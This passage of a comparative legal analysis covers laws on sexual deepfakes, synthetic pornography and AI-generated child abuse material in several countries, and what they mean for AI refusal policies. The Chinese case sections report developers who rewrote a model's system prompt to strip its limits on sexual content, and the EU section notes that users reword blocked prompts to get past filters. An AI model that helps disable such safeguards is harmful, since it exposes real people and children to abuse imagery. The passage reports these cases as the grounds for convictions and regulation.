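None of these definitions mentions swimwear, although a bikini and a set of underwear can cover the same skin. With a real photograph, a court can find out what the person was wearing. A generated picture shows no real garment, so the answer depends on what viewers take it to be. The setting probably decides most cases, since a plain two-piece that looks like swimwear on a beach may well look like underwear on a bed. If the pose is sexual or the fabric is see-through, the picture can meet the English definition even if no one decides which garment it shows.

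In English law, changing a photograph counts as "creating" a purported intimate image only if the result appears to show something intimate, or a person, that the original did not. Someone who adjusts the lighting in a real underwear photograph doesn't commit this offence, though sharing the result without consent could be another one.

A worldwide rule on "revealing clothing", like the one X adopted for its Grok account, is broader than all of these statutes, but a rule that covers only nudity is too narrow for England, Ireland and Australia.

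### Realistic images and recognisable people

The US federal offence covers an image only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. Crude composites may fail that test, and crude editing accounted for most of the material in the Korean judgments that Han studied. In England the image only has to appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person. An awkwardly pasted face can look like a photograph without convincing anyone that it is authentic, so the same file could be criminal in England but outside the US federal offence. Neither offence covers a drawing in an obviously hand-made style.

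If a visible "AI-generated" label counts as part of the picture, a defendant could argue that no reasonable viewer would mistake the whole picture for something authentic. The opposing argument is that the test concerns the depiction of the body, which the label does not change. Developers should not count on labels to make such pictures lawful, especially in countries where the law does not require deception.

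The US Act defines an identifiable individual as someone recognizable by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark, so a picture with the head cropped out can qualify. The New South Wales offence covers altering someone's image or voice, and also creating intimate material of a "simulated person" without the consent of the real person it is meant to represent. It therefore covers fakes with no original recording, where South Korea's law leaves a gap. The English and US definitions also cover images generated from scratch.

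The offences in New South Wales and South Korea also cover sound. The English and US federal offences cover only visual material, so they do not apply to a cloned voice, although harassment or fraud laws might.

### The European minimum and Denmark's proposal

The EU's Directive on Violence Against Women and Domestic Violence sets a minimum that member states must meet by June 2027 and may exceed. Article 5 requires them to criminalise producing or altering material that makes a person appear engaged in sexually explicit activities and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

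The European minimum covers making a deepfake only if it is later published and the publication is likely to cause serious harm. Its wording on fabricated material also mentions only sexual activities, while the parallel rule on genuine material includes a person's intimate parts as well. A fake nude of someone just standing may therefore fall outside the minimum, even if it is posted publicly. A state could meet its obligations and still permit the private nude, the first of the six test requests. EU membership is therefore not a very useful setting in a refusal policy, because the Dutch offence already goes well past the minimum and other national laws may not.

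Denmark's government has proposed amending copyright law to give people more control over AI-generated imitations of their faces and voices. The new personality right would cover realistic imitations of any kind, so a person could object to a fake advertisement as well as a fake sex video and would not have to show that the picture was sexual. The proposal targets people who make imitations available to the public and largely leaves private generation alone. In late August 2026, Bailie still described it as a proposal and reported continuing debate about whether Denmark needed the new rights and whether copyright, which normally protects works rather than people, was the right framework.

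### Civil penalties and removal within 48 hours

Authorities can also act without a criminal conviction. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ordered a man to pay a penalty of A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women online. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had brought the case under the Online Safety Act. The proceedings were civil, so the man did not face prison for the posts. Because the penalty was for posting, the case does not show how an Australian court would treat an image that stayed private.

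The United States and the United Kingdom both give platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate images after a report. The US duty comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a reporting process. The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. The complainant does not have to prove harm, so a platform may have to remove an image even if its publisher could not be convicted of a crime.

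The British duty took effect on 29 June 2026 under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Platforms must act as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most, according to the government's overarching factsheet. The Act also bans nudification tools.

### Pornography with no real person in it

All of the offences above protect someone whose likeness appears in the image. Obscenity and pornography laws can apply even when the image depicts no real person, and consent then has little or no role.

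In the United States, sexual material about adults is generally protected speech unless it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Community standards can vary within the country. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish an adult for merely possessing obscene material at home. Together, these rulings allow broad freedom for private sexual pictures of invented adults, and somewhat less for a company that distributes them.

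By contrast, Britain now bans particular kinds of pornography, whether or not real people took part. *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the new offences took effect on 6 November 2026. They apply in England and Wales (UK Ministry of Justice, 2026) and cover pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, of penetrative sex between relatives, and of sexual activity in which an adult pretends to be under 16.

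For strangulation, the portrayal must be explicit and realistic, and a reasonable person must think the people in it are real. Possession carries up to two years in prison and publication up to five. A government speaker in the House of Lords confirmed that AI-generated images count if the people look real (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The speaker justified the two-year maximum partly by arguing that much of this material does not show an unlawful act actually taking place.

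Strangely, the defences to possession are, on paper, less favourable to a user who generates an image with no real victim than to a couple who record a similar scene. Someone who directly took part in the act has a defence if it involved no non-consensual harm, so a couple can keep a recording of their own consensual behaviour. A user who generates a scene with two invented people can't use that defence because the user did not take part in anything. Other defences remain, for example for people with a legitimate reason to have the image, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution.

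The offence covering images of sex between relatives depends partly on accompanying words. The viewer may take account of sound or information that accompanies the image, and pretending to be related is enough unless the pretence is fanciful. A caption calling two adults brother and sister can therefore make an ordinary sex scene a prohibited image. For step-relatives, at least one of the two must also be, or pretend to be, under 18. A classifier that checks only the finished picture would miss a relationship stated in a caption. Checking the prompt could catch it, but the prompt is not always "associated" with the file, and a user could add the caption later.

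### China's obscenity law and the Alien Chat case

China's law is much broader. Article 367 of its Criminal Law defines obscene articles as those that explicitly depict sexual behaviour or blatantly promote pornography. It exempts scientific works about human physiology and medicine, and works of artistic value that contain erotic content. Article 363 punishes producing, copying, publishing, selling or disseminating obscene articles for profit, with up to three years in prison in ordinary cases, three to ten years in serious ones, and up to life in the most serious. Neither provision requires the material to depict a real person, and written text can qualify.

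Courts have applied this law to the developers of an AI companion app called Alien Chat. From May 2023 the defendants built the app on a foreign language model, rewriting the system prompt to get past the model's limits on sexual content. The app went on sale the next month. It promoted popular characters through a ranking and rewarded their creators. When police intervened, it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about US$500,000). *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026) reports these details from the first-instance judgment.

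Police examiners sampled the conversations of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of 12,495 chat segments (about 29%) as obscene. They found at least one such segment for 141 of the users. The share among all users could have been lower because the sample contained only paying customers, but the sexual material still seems too common to be an occasional error.

Police detained the two defendants in April 2024 after a user complained. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene articles for profit. Both appealed. The appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to consider expert evidence on the technology (The Star, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene articles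 for profit but left both sentences unchanged.

The authorities struggled throughout the case to classify what the developers had done. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (Beijing News, 2026) reports that police detained one defendant for producing obscene articles, and that prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating them and for illegal use of an information network. At trial, the prosecution alleged only dissemination. The district court convicted both developers only of production, largely because they had written the prompts that made a continuous flow of obscene output possible.

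Neither "producing" nor "disseminating" describes the developers' conduct well. The developers did not write the conversations, and each user chose what to type, so "producing" stretches the ordinary meaning of authorship. "Disseminating" suggests an audience, but most of these chats had one reader, who had helped to create them. The final verdict combines the two descriptions, which decides the case for these defendants but does not make the legal theory much clearer.

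*“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (Legal Daily, 2026) describes a case about both text and pictures in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons. Six people, led by a former programmer at a large games company, disabled a model's restrictions and offered it on an overseas platform from January 2025. Customers chose a character, paid for sexual chat and spent points on pictures. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones but earned only about $24,000. Examiners checked 12,500 of the still images and classed more than 9,000 as obscene.

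The defendants argued that the users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants substantially controlled what the model produced. It therefore treated the developers as the producers and sentenced them to terms of between three years and one month and three years and ten months. None of them appealed. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said sentencing should distinguish public circulation from closed conversations and take into account how easily AI inflates the number of images.

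Both sets of defendants had deliberately removed restrictions to sell sexual content, and the Yuyao judge said that a general model with built-in filters is not in itself a criminal tool. The cases are therefore weak authority for prosecuting a company whose reasonably careful filter sometimes fails, but much stronger authority for prosecuting one that switches on an "adult mode" for paying customers in China. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) quotes Wang Xiaohua, a law professor who wants companies to control their companion apps' prompt settings during development, which is close to where both courts located the wrongdoing.

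### Four requests about adults

If the generator complies, a user who asks for the private nude commits an offence in England, Florida, Texas, the Netherlands and the Australian states listed above. The US federal offence applies only if the user publishes the result, and the main offences in Canada and Ireland also depend on distribution. Refusing the private nude everywhere would block some requests that are lawful where the user lives, but probably few people have a good reason to want a nude of someone who has not agreed to it.

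The legality of the swimwear picture depends more on the country. The US federal offence does not cover it. In England, a picture of someone in an ordinary, opaque swimsuit and a non-sexual pose is probably lawful, but underwear, transparent fabric or a sexual pose can make the image intimate. A developer who wants one rule could refuse edits that show more of a real person's body than the original photograph does. That rule would also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own model into next season's stock, unless the policy includes a way to confirm the model's consent.

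In England and the United States, it is generally lawful to generate an ordinary realistic nude of an invented adult in private. An accidental resemblance to a stranger should not change that in England, where the offence requires an intention to create an image of another person. The image can still be unlawful in England if it falls under one of the 2026 bans, for example because it shows strangulation. In China, an operator that sells explicit pictures of invented people risks prison, as the Yuyao case shows.

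Legal systems differ most on the written story. The English deepfake offences and the 2026 pornography bans cover only images, although the Obscene Publications Act 1959 can apply to published text. In the United States, a sexual story about adults is protected unless it meets the obscenity test, and few stories with any literary merit do. In China, a developer, rather than the reader, was sentenced to four years in prison over private written conversations.

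## When sexual material counts as child sexual abuse material

Consent decides most cases about sexual deepfakes of adults, but it is irrelevant when the picture shows a child, and the penalties are then usually far heavier. Countries broadly agree that recordings of real abuse count as child sexual abuse material. They disagree about the age at which someone stops being a child, whether a real child has to be involved, how to classify a composite with a real child's face, and whether drawings or written stories count.

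### The age line

South Korea's Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses protects people under 19, while US federal law, the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada set the limit at 18. The Act covers visual material that shows sexual acts and depicts either a child or youth, or a person or "expression" (such as a drawing or computer-generated figure) that viewers can clearly recognise as one. Sexual acts include exposing the body in a way that would cause ordinary people sexual shame or disgust. Producing such material carries five years to life in prison. A refusal rule that protects only people under 18, like OpenAI's, therefore omits 18-year-olds, whom the Korean law still protects.

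Even the Korean age limit has changed recently. NCMEC's *Republic of Korea* (2024), a legal questionnaire published by the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, contains a translation under which people stop counting as youths on 1 January of the year they turn 19. The definition South Korea's Supreme Court quoted in August 2025 has no such exclusion. Someone with a December birthday now apparently counts as a youth for most of another year, and an operator relying on the older translation would get this wrong.

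The Korean age of consent is lower. The Criminal Act (same translation) punishes adults who have sex with someone under 16, so sex with a 17-year-old can be lawful, but filming it is a serious crime. In case 2025Do7992, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that when a real person under 19 appears in sexual material, it does not matter whether they look under age. Neither the minor's agreement nor an intention to keep the recording private was a defence.

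The law has to judge generated people by appearance, and countries word that test differently. South Korea requires that viewers can "clearly" recognise a child, which should give the benefit of the doubt to someone who generates a young-looking adult. In England, a computer-made image counts if the predominant impression is of a child, even if some physical features are adult. Canada's Criminal Code covers a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18, so a caption or a school setting can matter as much as the body. Under any of these tests, it should not help much to say that a childlike character is several centuries old, as is common in Japanese animation.

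Developers have to set the age threshold for refusal some way above the legal one, because software that estimates age from a face can easily be wrong by a few years, and a single year may separate a lawful picture from an unlawful one.

### Whether a real child must be involved

Japan has the narrowest rule. In January 2020 its Supreme Court held that "child pornography" in the country's statute means a depiction of a real child. The defendant had made computer graphics from photographs of real girls, so his conviction stood. The definition excludes figures that an artist or an image model has invented, however realistic they look.

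The United States reached a similar position through constitutional rulings. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual material featuring children even if it was not legally obscene, mainly because making the material abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession at home as well. In 1996, Congress also banned computer-generated images that merely appeared to show a minor.

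The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). No child took part in making a virtual image, so the reasoning of *Ferber* did not apply. The ban also covered material that was not obscene and therefore had constitutional protection. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, an offence that depends mainly on obscenity. It covers "a visual depiction of any kind" and does not require the minor to exist.

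In August 2026 a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that charging Anderegg with this offence for possessing such images at home was unconstitutional as applied to him. Prosecutors alleged that he used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his own laptop to generate realistic sexual images of children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They conceded that the images in the charges did not depict any actual child. Judge Lee (2026) wrote for the panel that *Stanley v. Georgia* protected possession at home, and that *Ashcroft* prevented the court from treating virtual images like recordings of real children.

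The ruling is narrow. It affirmed the dismissal of one of four counts, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The prosecution also told the judges that its possession case rested solely on what he had in his home. In the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court distinguishes this from importing, transporting or selling obscene material, which *Stanley* does not protect. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, where people may for now have a right to keep obscene images at home even though they could go to prison for making them.

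Most of the other countries compared here do not require a real child if the image is realistic. British law prohibits making, possessing or distributing an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* quotes the definition of a pseudo-photograph as any image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". Canadian and Australian laws also cover representations of children who do not exist.

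The EU's minimum rules, in Directive 2011/93/EU, cover material showing a child, or a person who appears to be one, in sexually explicit conduct, and also "realistic images" of a child in such conduct. But member states may exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps only for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and the maker used no pornographic material showing a child or an apparent child. That last condition predates image models. If a developer trained a model on pictures scraped from the web that included abuse images, a court would have to decide whether a user who typed a prompt had "used" those images.

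The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to clarify its coverage of AI-generated material, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2025. Member states get time to change their laws after any revision, so national offences still largely follow the 2011 directive and can differ on private generation.

### Composites that use a real child's face

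A composite falls between a recording of abuse and a wholly invented picture. South Korea's leading decision on composites is 2024Do17801, of 14 August 2025. The defendant used photographs of one minor to make two kinds of sexual picture. One joined the victim's face to an unknown woman's naked body. For the other, the defendant staged a sexual act against the victim's photograph and photographed the result. Prosecutors charged the defendant with producing child sexual exploitation material, the Korean statute's name for child sexual abuse material, and, as a fallback, with the sexual deepfake offence in Article 14-2.

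The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that a child "appears" in child sexual abuse material only if the real child takes part in the sexual conduct it shows. The creator of a composite or deepfake makes the image of the child, so the real child does not "appear" in it. It can still qualify as an "expression" that viewers can clearly recognise as a child, if it shows sexual acts.

To decide whether it does, courts must weigh everything the picture and its context provide:

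- the figure's appearance and physical development
- the actual age and identity of the person
- where the picture came from and how it was made
- the background and the situation it presents

The Court nevertheless upheld the acquittal on the child-protection charge and left the conviction under Article 14-2 in place. It did not explain how these factors applied to the two pictures. It criticised the appeal court for reasoning that the child did "appear" in the staged photograph, then said only that the appeal court's conclusion was right. Lower courts therefore know that the test led to an acquittal in this case, but they have no example of how to apply it.

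Producing child sexual exploitation material carries at least five years in prison, while Article 14-2 carries at most seven and allows a fine. The decision probably surprised some prosecutors, since trial courts had convicted people under the heavier statute. Lee Jung-yoon, in *30s Sentenced to 4 Years for Nude Photos and Composites*, reported that a Seoul court sentenced a man in 2020 for selling composites of under-age members of a girl group, on charges that included producing and distributing obscene material under the child-protection act.

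In 2026 a court in Cheonan applied the narrower approach when it acquitted a buyer. The man, in his twenties, had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for composites that put the faces of under-age female celebrities on nude photographs of other women. The court said the pictures were fabricated and that there was "no room" to consider them child sexual exploitation material, according to Herald Business. The court also said that being in an idol group does not make it common knowledge that someone is under 19, and that the images were so poor that anyone could recognise them as fakes.

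Some of these reasons do not fit the Supreme Court's test. Fabrication alone cannot exclude a picture, because the Court said that composites can qualify. Poor quality is also a weak reason, because the test is whether the figure is clearly recognisable as a child, and even an obviously unreal picture, such as a drawing, can meet it. The point about age is stronger, although the Court listed a person's actual age as a factor without saying that the public must know it.

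The acquittal covered only the charge of possessing child sexual exploitation material. It does not mean the composite was lawful, because Article 14-2 separately punishes buying or keeping a sexual deepfake.

US law is stricter about composite images of real children than about images of invented children. The federal definition of child pornography includes an image that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The minor must be recognisable, for example by their face, but prosecutors do not have to prove who it is. The plaintiffs in *Ashcroft* did not challenge this rule, and the Supreme Court remarked that altered images "implicate the interests of real children". In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that the Constitution does not protect such images. The main uncertainty is which images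 are explicit enough, because "sexually explicit conduct" includes a lascivious display of the genitals but probably not every nude.

A photorealistic composite is a pseudo-photograph in England and a realistic image of a child under the EU directive, so both systems can treat it as child sexual abuse material. Canadian and Australian law also covers it. Japan's position is less certain because its statute concerns the depiction of a real child's body or pose, and a defendant could argue that a composite with an adult's body depicts only the child's face.

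### Drawings

Changing "photograph" to "sketch" in a prompt can change which offence the resulting picture falls under in English law. A picture that does not look like a photograph may be a "prohibited image" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Possessing one is punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the child is imaginary. The image must be pornographic and "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", and it must focus on intimate parts of a child's body or portray one of several listed sexual acts. These conditions exclude much innocent or merely tasteless art. According to the British factsheet, an AI-generated image is most likely to be a pseudo-photograph but could be a prohibited image.

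South Korea punishes a drawing under the same provision as a recording of a real child, so the five-year minimum for production applies on paper to both. An explicit cartoon of an invented schoolgirl can therefore be child sexual exploitation material. Under the Supreme Court's treatment of composites, however, a fake nude of a real schoolgirl may fall under the lighter deepfake offence, even though the real child suffers more, because the statute defines the material by what the picture shows.

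Section 1466A expressly covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, but prosecutors must generally prove that the work is obscene. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions for receiving obscene Japanese cartoons through a computer. The Seventh Circuit treated *Whorley* as consistent with Anderegg's victory because *Whorley* concerned the movement of the material and Anderegg's possession count did not.

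The EU directive's category of realistic images excludes obviously hand-drawn cartoons, though member states may prohibit those too. Japan's child pornography law does not cover invented characters, so sexual depictions of them are limited mainly by the general offence of distributing obscene material. Canadian law covers any visual representation, whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means, so it includes drawings.

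### Written stories

Most definitions of child sexual abuse material are limited to images. South Korea's definition lists only visual formats, and the EU directive and Japan's statute do not cover prose. In England, possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children is an offence, and the 2026 Act extends the offence to guidance on making AI-generated abuse images, but it does not cover novels. US obscenity law can apply to text, as it did to some of the emails in *Whorley*.

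Canada's definition is much wider. It includes written material that advocates illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, or whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. A legitimate purpose such as art, education or medicine is a defence if the material poses no undue risk of harm to minors. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the possession offence but exempted works that a person creates alone and keeps only for private use.

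Someone who asks a hosted chatbot for a story would have trouble relying on that exemption, because the user did not write the text alone in any ordinary sense and the operator may well keep a copy. A private diary avoids both problems and seems closer to what the judges had in mind.

The limits of the Canadian rule are contested even for conventional novels. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted Yvan Godbout, whose horror version of *Hansel and Gretel* included a passage about child abuse, and held parts of the law on written material unconstitutional. A model that refuses every mention of abuse would refuse both Godbout's novel and a survivor's memoir. The Canadian wording is meant to separate such works from erotica based on their purpose and the work as a whole, both of which are hard to judge from a few paragraphs of a chat.

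Australian federal law and New South Wales law both cover material that "describes" a child as well as material that depicts one. On 10 February 2026, a court in western Sydney found the novelist Lauren Mastrosa guilty over *Daddy's Little Toy*, which 21 advance readers had seen (1News, *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds*, 2026). The book is about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man.

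Despite the character's stated age, Judge Bree Chisholm found that the description left readers with a mental image of a man engaging in sexual activity with a young child, according to Bolza's *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*. The court convicted Mastrosa of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. She received an 18-month community corrections order at her sentencing on 28 April, which 1News' *Sydney ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* (2026) also covered, and went on the Child Protection Register for eight years.

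This is a local court's decision, and Mastrosa can appeal, so it does not set a rule for the whole country. But it does show that in New South Wales, checking that the characters are adults is not enough to clear a request for a story. Role-play between adults is ordinary in erotic fiction, and the judge's reasoning depends on how vividly the writing presents an adult as a small child. A developer could reasonably refuse stories that vividly present an adult this way while still allowing most sexual writing about adults.

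### Harm to a child, and harm from the market

Two reasons support these laws, and they justify different definitions. One is the harm to the child in the picture. A recording of abuse preserves what happened to the victim, and every new viewer adds to the injury. A composite attaches a recognisable child to a sexual scene that classmates or relatives may see, even though it records no abuse. The British factsheet says offenders make images of children they know and of people who have already suffered abuse. It also describes a webpage linking to AI models with the likenesses of 128 named victims.

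This reason supports bans on composites even if a defendant never shares them, because the child has to live with the risk. It does not apply to a cartoon of a fictional child, so governments justify banning those images by their wider effects. The images may help offenders groom children, get offenders used to the idea of abuse, or sustain a market that also rewards people for recording real abuse. The prosecutor in the Mastrosa case argued that the novel normalised child abuse material and fuelled the market for exploitation. The defence replied that the characters were fictional, the copies had been destroyed, and Mastrosa had made a mistake while trying to write an erotic book.

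The free-expression objection is that the law should punish abuse, and that a tendency to encourage bad thoughts is not enough reason to ban a book or picture. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court accepted much of this, finding only a remote connection between virtual images and abuse. It also doubted the market argument, because if computer images were a perfect substitute, producers would have little reason to risk prosecution by abusing real children.

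That argument about substitutes holds only if buyers do not care whether the abuse is real. The British factsheet says some closed forums require newly recorded abuse for entry, which suggests that some buyers care very much. If so, synthetic images will not replace real ones. But this weakens the opposite claim too, that banning synthetic images would shrink demand for real recordings.

Evidence that the images themselves cause abuse remains thin. In Anderegg's case, the government restated its arguments from 2002, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive. They cited a 2021 report in which the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure doesn't establish the order of events or causation, and it covers people convicted under federal child-pornography law,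 not users of drawings. The commission had earlier reported that most research did not find that viewing the material caused sexual offences in the absence of other risk factors.

Governments have a stronger argument based on enforcement difficulties than they did in 2002. Investigators who find a realistic picture may have to search for a child who does not exist, and offenders may disguise real recordings as AI output. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase given in the factsheet implies about 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it.

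Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI production on this scale justifies reconsidering the reasons behind *Ashcroft*. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, and two of the three Seventh Circuit judges asked for its guidance. Those two judges noted, though the government had not, that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, so a "virtual" picture may depend on real victims.

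The training-data argument is a good reason to control what developers put into their models, but it is less convincing as a reason to punish every drawing, because drawing by hand requires no dataset. The enforcement argument is also less convincing for cartoons, because nobody mistakes them for recordings. The evidence supports banning composites and, somewhat less firmly, photorealistic images of invented children. The case for punishing private drawings and stories rests mostly on moral judgment and on a normalising effect that researchers have yet to establish.

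### The composite and the drawing

The table applies these definitions to the two test requests involving apparent minors and adds the position on sexual writing about children. It assumes the composite is realistic and explicit.

| Jurisdiction | Composite with a real 17-year-old's face | Drawing of an invented child | Written story about a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Abuse material if clearly recognisable as a child; otherwise a sexual deepfake | Yes, if clearly recognisable as a child | No |
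| United States (federal) | Yes | Only if obscene; one appeals court protects possession at home | Only under general obscenity law |
| England and Wales | Yes, if the predominant impression is of a child | Yes, if it meets the test for prohibited images | Only under general obscenity law |
| EU minimum | Yes | No, unless realistic | No |
| Japan | Uncertain | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
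| Australia (federal) | Yes | Yes, if offensive to reasonable people | Yes, if offensive to reasonable people |

There is no good case for making an exception for the composite in any country. Even where the child-protection statute may not apply, another law often does, such as Article 14-2 in South Korea. In England, if the 17-year-old looks like an adult in the finished picture, the offence of creating a purported intimate image should cover it, though the maximum sentence is six months, far below the ten years for making an indecent pseudo-photograph. An image generator will have difficulty recognising the request, because a photograph can't prove that someone is 17 and the body may be an adult's. A filter that judges only the result could therefore easily pass it. A rule against sexualising any real person without proof of consent covers the composite without requiring an age estimate.

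Countries differ much more on the drawing. A user who generates it privately in Japan probably commits no offence, while the same act in South Korea could in theory bring at least five years in prison. In England the picture is illegal only if it is obscene as well as sexual, and in Canada a user might try to rely on the exemption for self-made private works.

The American ruling in Anderegg's appeal covers only what he kept at home, and he allegedly ran the model on his own laptop. By contrast, a company that generates an obscene drawing on its servers and sends it to a customer is distributing it across a network, where *Stanley* protects neither the company nor the customer. The operator of a hosted model therefore has a legal reason to refuse the drawing even for users in Wisconsin, where the possession charge failed.

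## Laws that apply to the AI tool itself

Most of the offences compared so far punish a person for making, sharing or keeping a picture. In 2026 the European Union and the United Kingdom also began to regulate the systems that generate such pictures. Texas and California had already passed narrower laws of this kind. These laws make a company liable for the product itself, so courts need not treat the company as its users' accomplice, or as the producer of their conversations, as China's courts did.

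### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI practices outright, such as social scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate non-consensual intimate material and one on systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

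EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislature's reasons. An independent website reproduces the new regulation's recitals in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 has most of the detail that matters for refusals.

A provider, meaning whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service, breaks the bans by offering a system intended for making the prohibited material, such as a nudification app. A provider also breaks them by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of that system. Companies may still develop models that can generate realistic images.

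After the Grok scandal, few makers of image generators could say that sexual deepfakes were unforeseeable. The word "reproducible" helps them a little more, because it presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. But a prompt that works one time in fifty is reproducible for anyone willing to keep trying. In OpenAI's own test, about one sexual prompt in 200 got through, and at the scale of a large provider even rare failures become numerous. Such a company will therefore have to defend itself by pointing to its safeguards.

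Recital 12 gives examples of suitable safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on output
- guardrails that check prompts while the system runs
- classifiers and filters
- usage restrictions and the detection of abuse
- a procedure for reporting material and acting on the reports

This list covers most of the layers at which a refusal can happen. A provider does not necessarily need all of them, because the measures only have to be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that require no significant technical modification. A provider should therefore plan for users who reword a blocked prompt, but it probably does not need to plan, at release, for users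 who retrain the model.

The duty continues after release. When someone finds or reports a way around the safeguards, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed the system. The operator of a hosted model can be expected to do more, such as tracking and reporting misuse within the limits of privacy law. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later.

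### Which pictures the European ban covers

The ban on non-consensual intimate material covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person must look realistic but the setting need not, so a convincing nude of a politician on the moon would count, even if the body looks nothing like the politician's own. The ban also covers realistic voices, but it excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

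The European ban differs clearly from English law on underwear. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if they show no intimate parts. A tool that could only put strangers into opaque bikinis would probably fall outside the ban, although X promised in January 2026 to geoblock this kind of edit.

The ban also does not cover some edits to pictures that are already intimate, such as changing the background of a nude photograph, adding a heading or adjusting the brightness, provided that the edit does not expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act. To apply this rule, a classifier would have to compare the uploaded picture with the edited one, because it cannot tell from the edited picture alone which parts of the nudity were already there.

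The ban does not apply to a picture if the person shown has given consent that is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Clothes try-on services and medical simulations are therefore possible with consent, and doctors may exceptionally proceed without it if the patient cannot give it. A service intended for intimate pictures of real people should include a way to collect consent reliably and to demonstrate it later. Recital 12 does not prescribe a method, but a box that the user ticks on someone else's behalf seems unreliable.

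The recitals set no comparable limits for child sexual abuse material, and consent is irrelevant to that ban. They describe the ban as aligned with the 2011 directive, so an obviously hand-drawn cartoon probably falls outside the ban. The phrase "wholly or partially synthetic material" means that no real child has to be involved.

Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, break the bans only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Producing such material by accident does not break the bans, nor does using a badly protected system for lawful work. The AI Act also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague for personal use may therefore commit a crime under national law without breaking the AI Act. A website that fabricates celebrity pornography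 to attract visitors does break the Act.

### Fines and enforcers

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a typical nudification site risks a much smaller fine.

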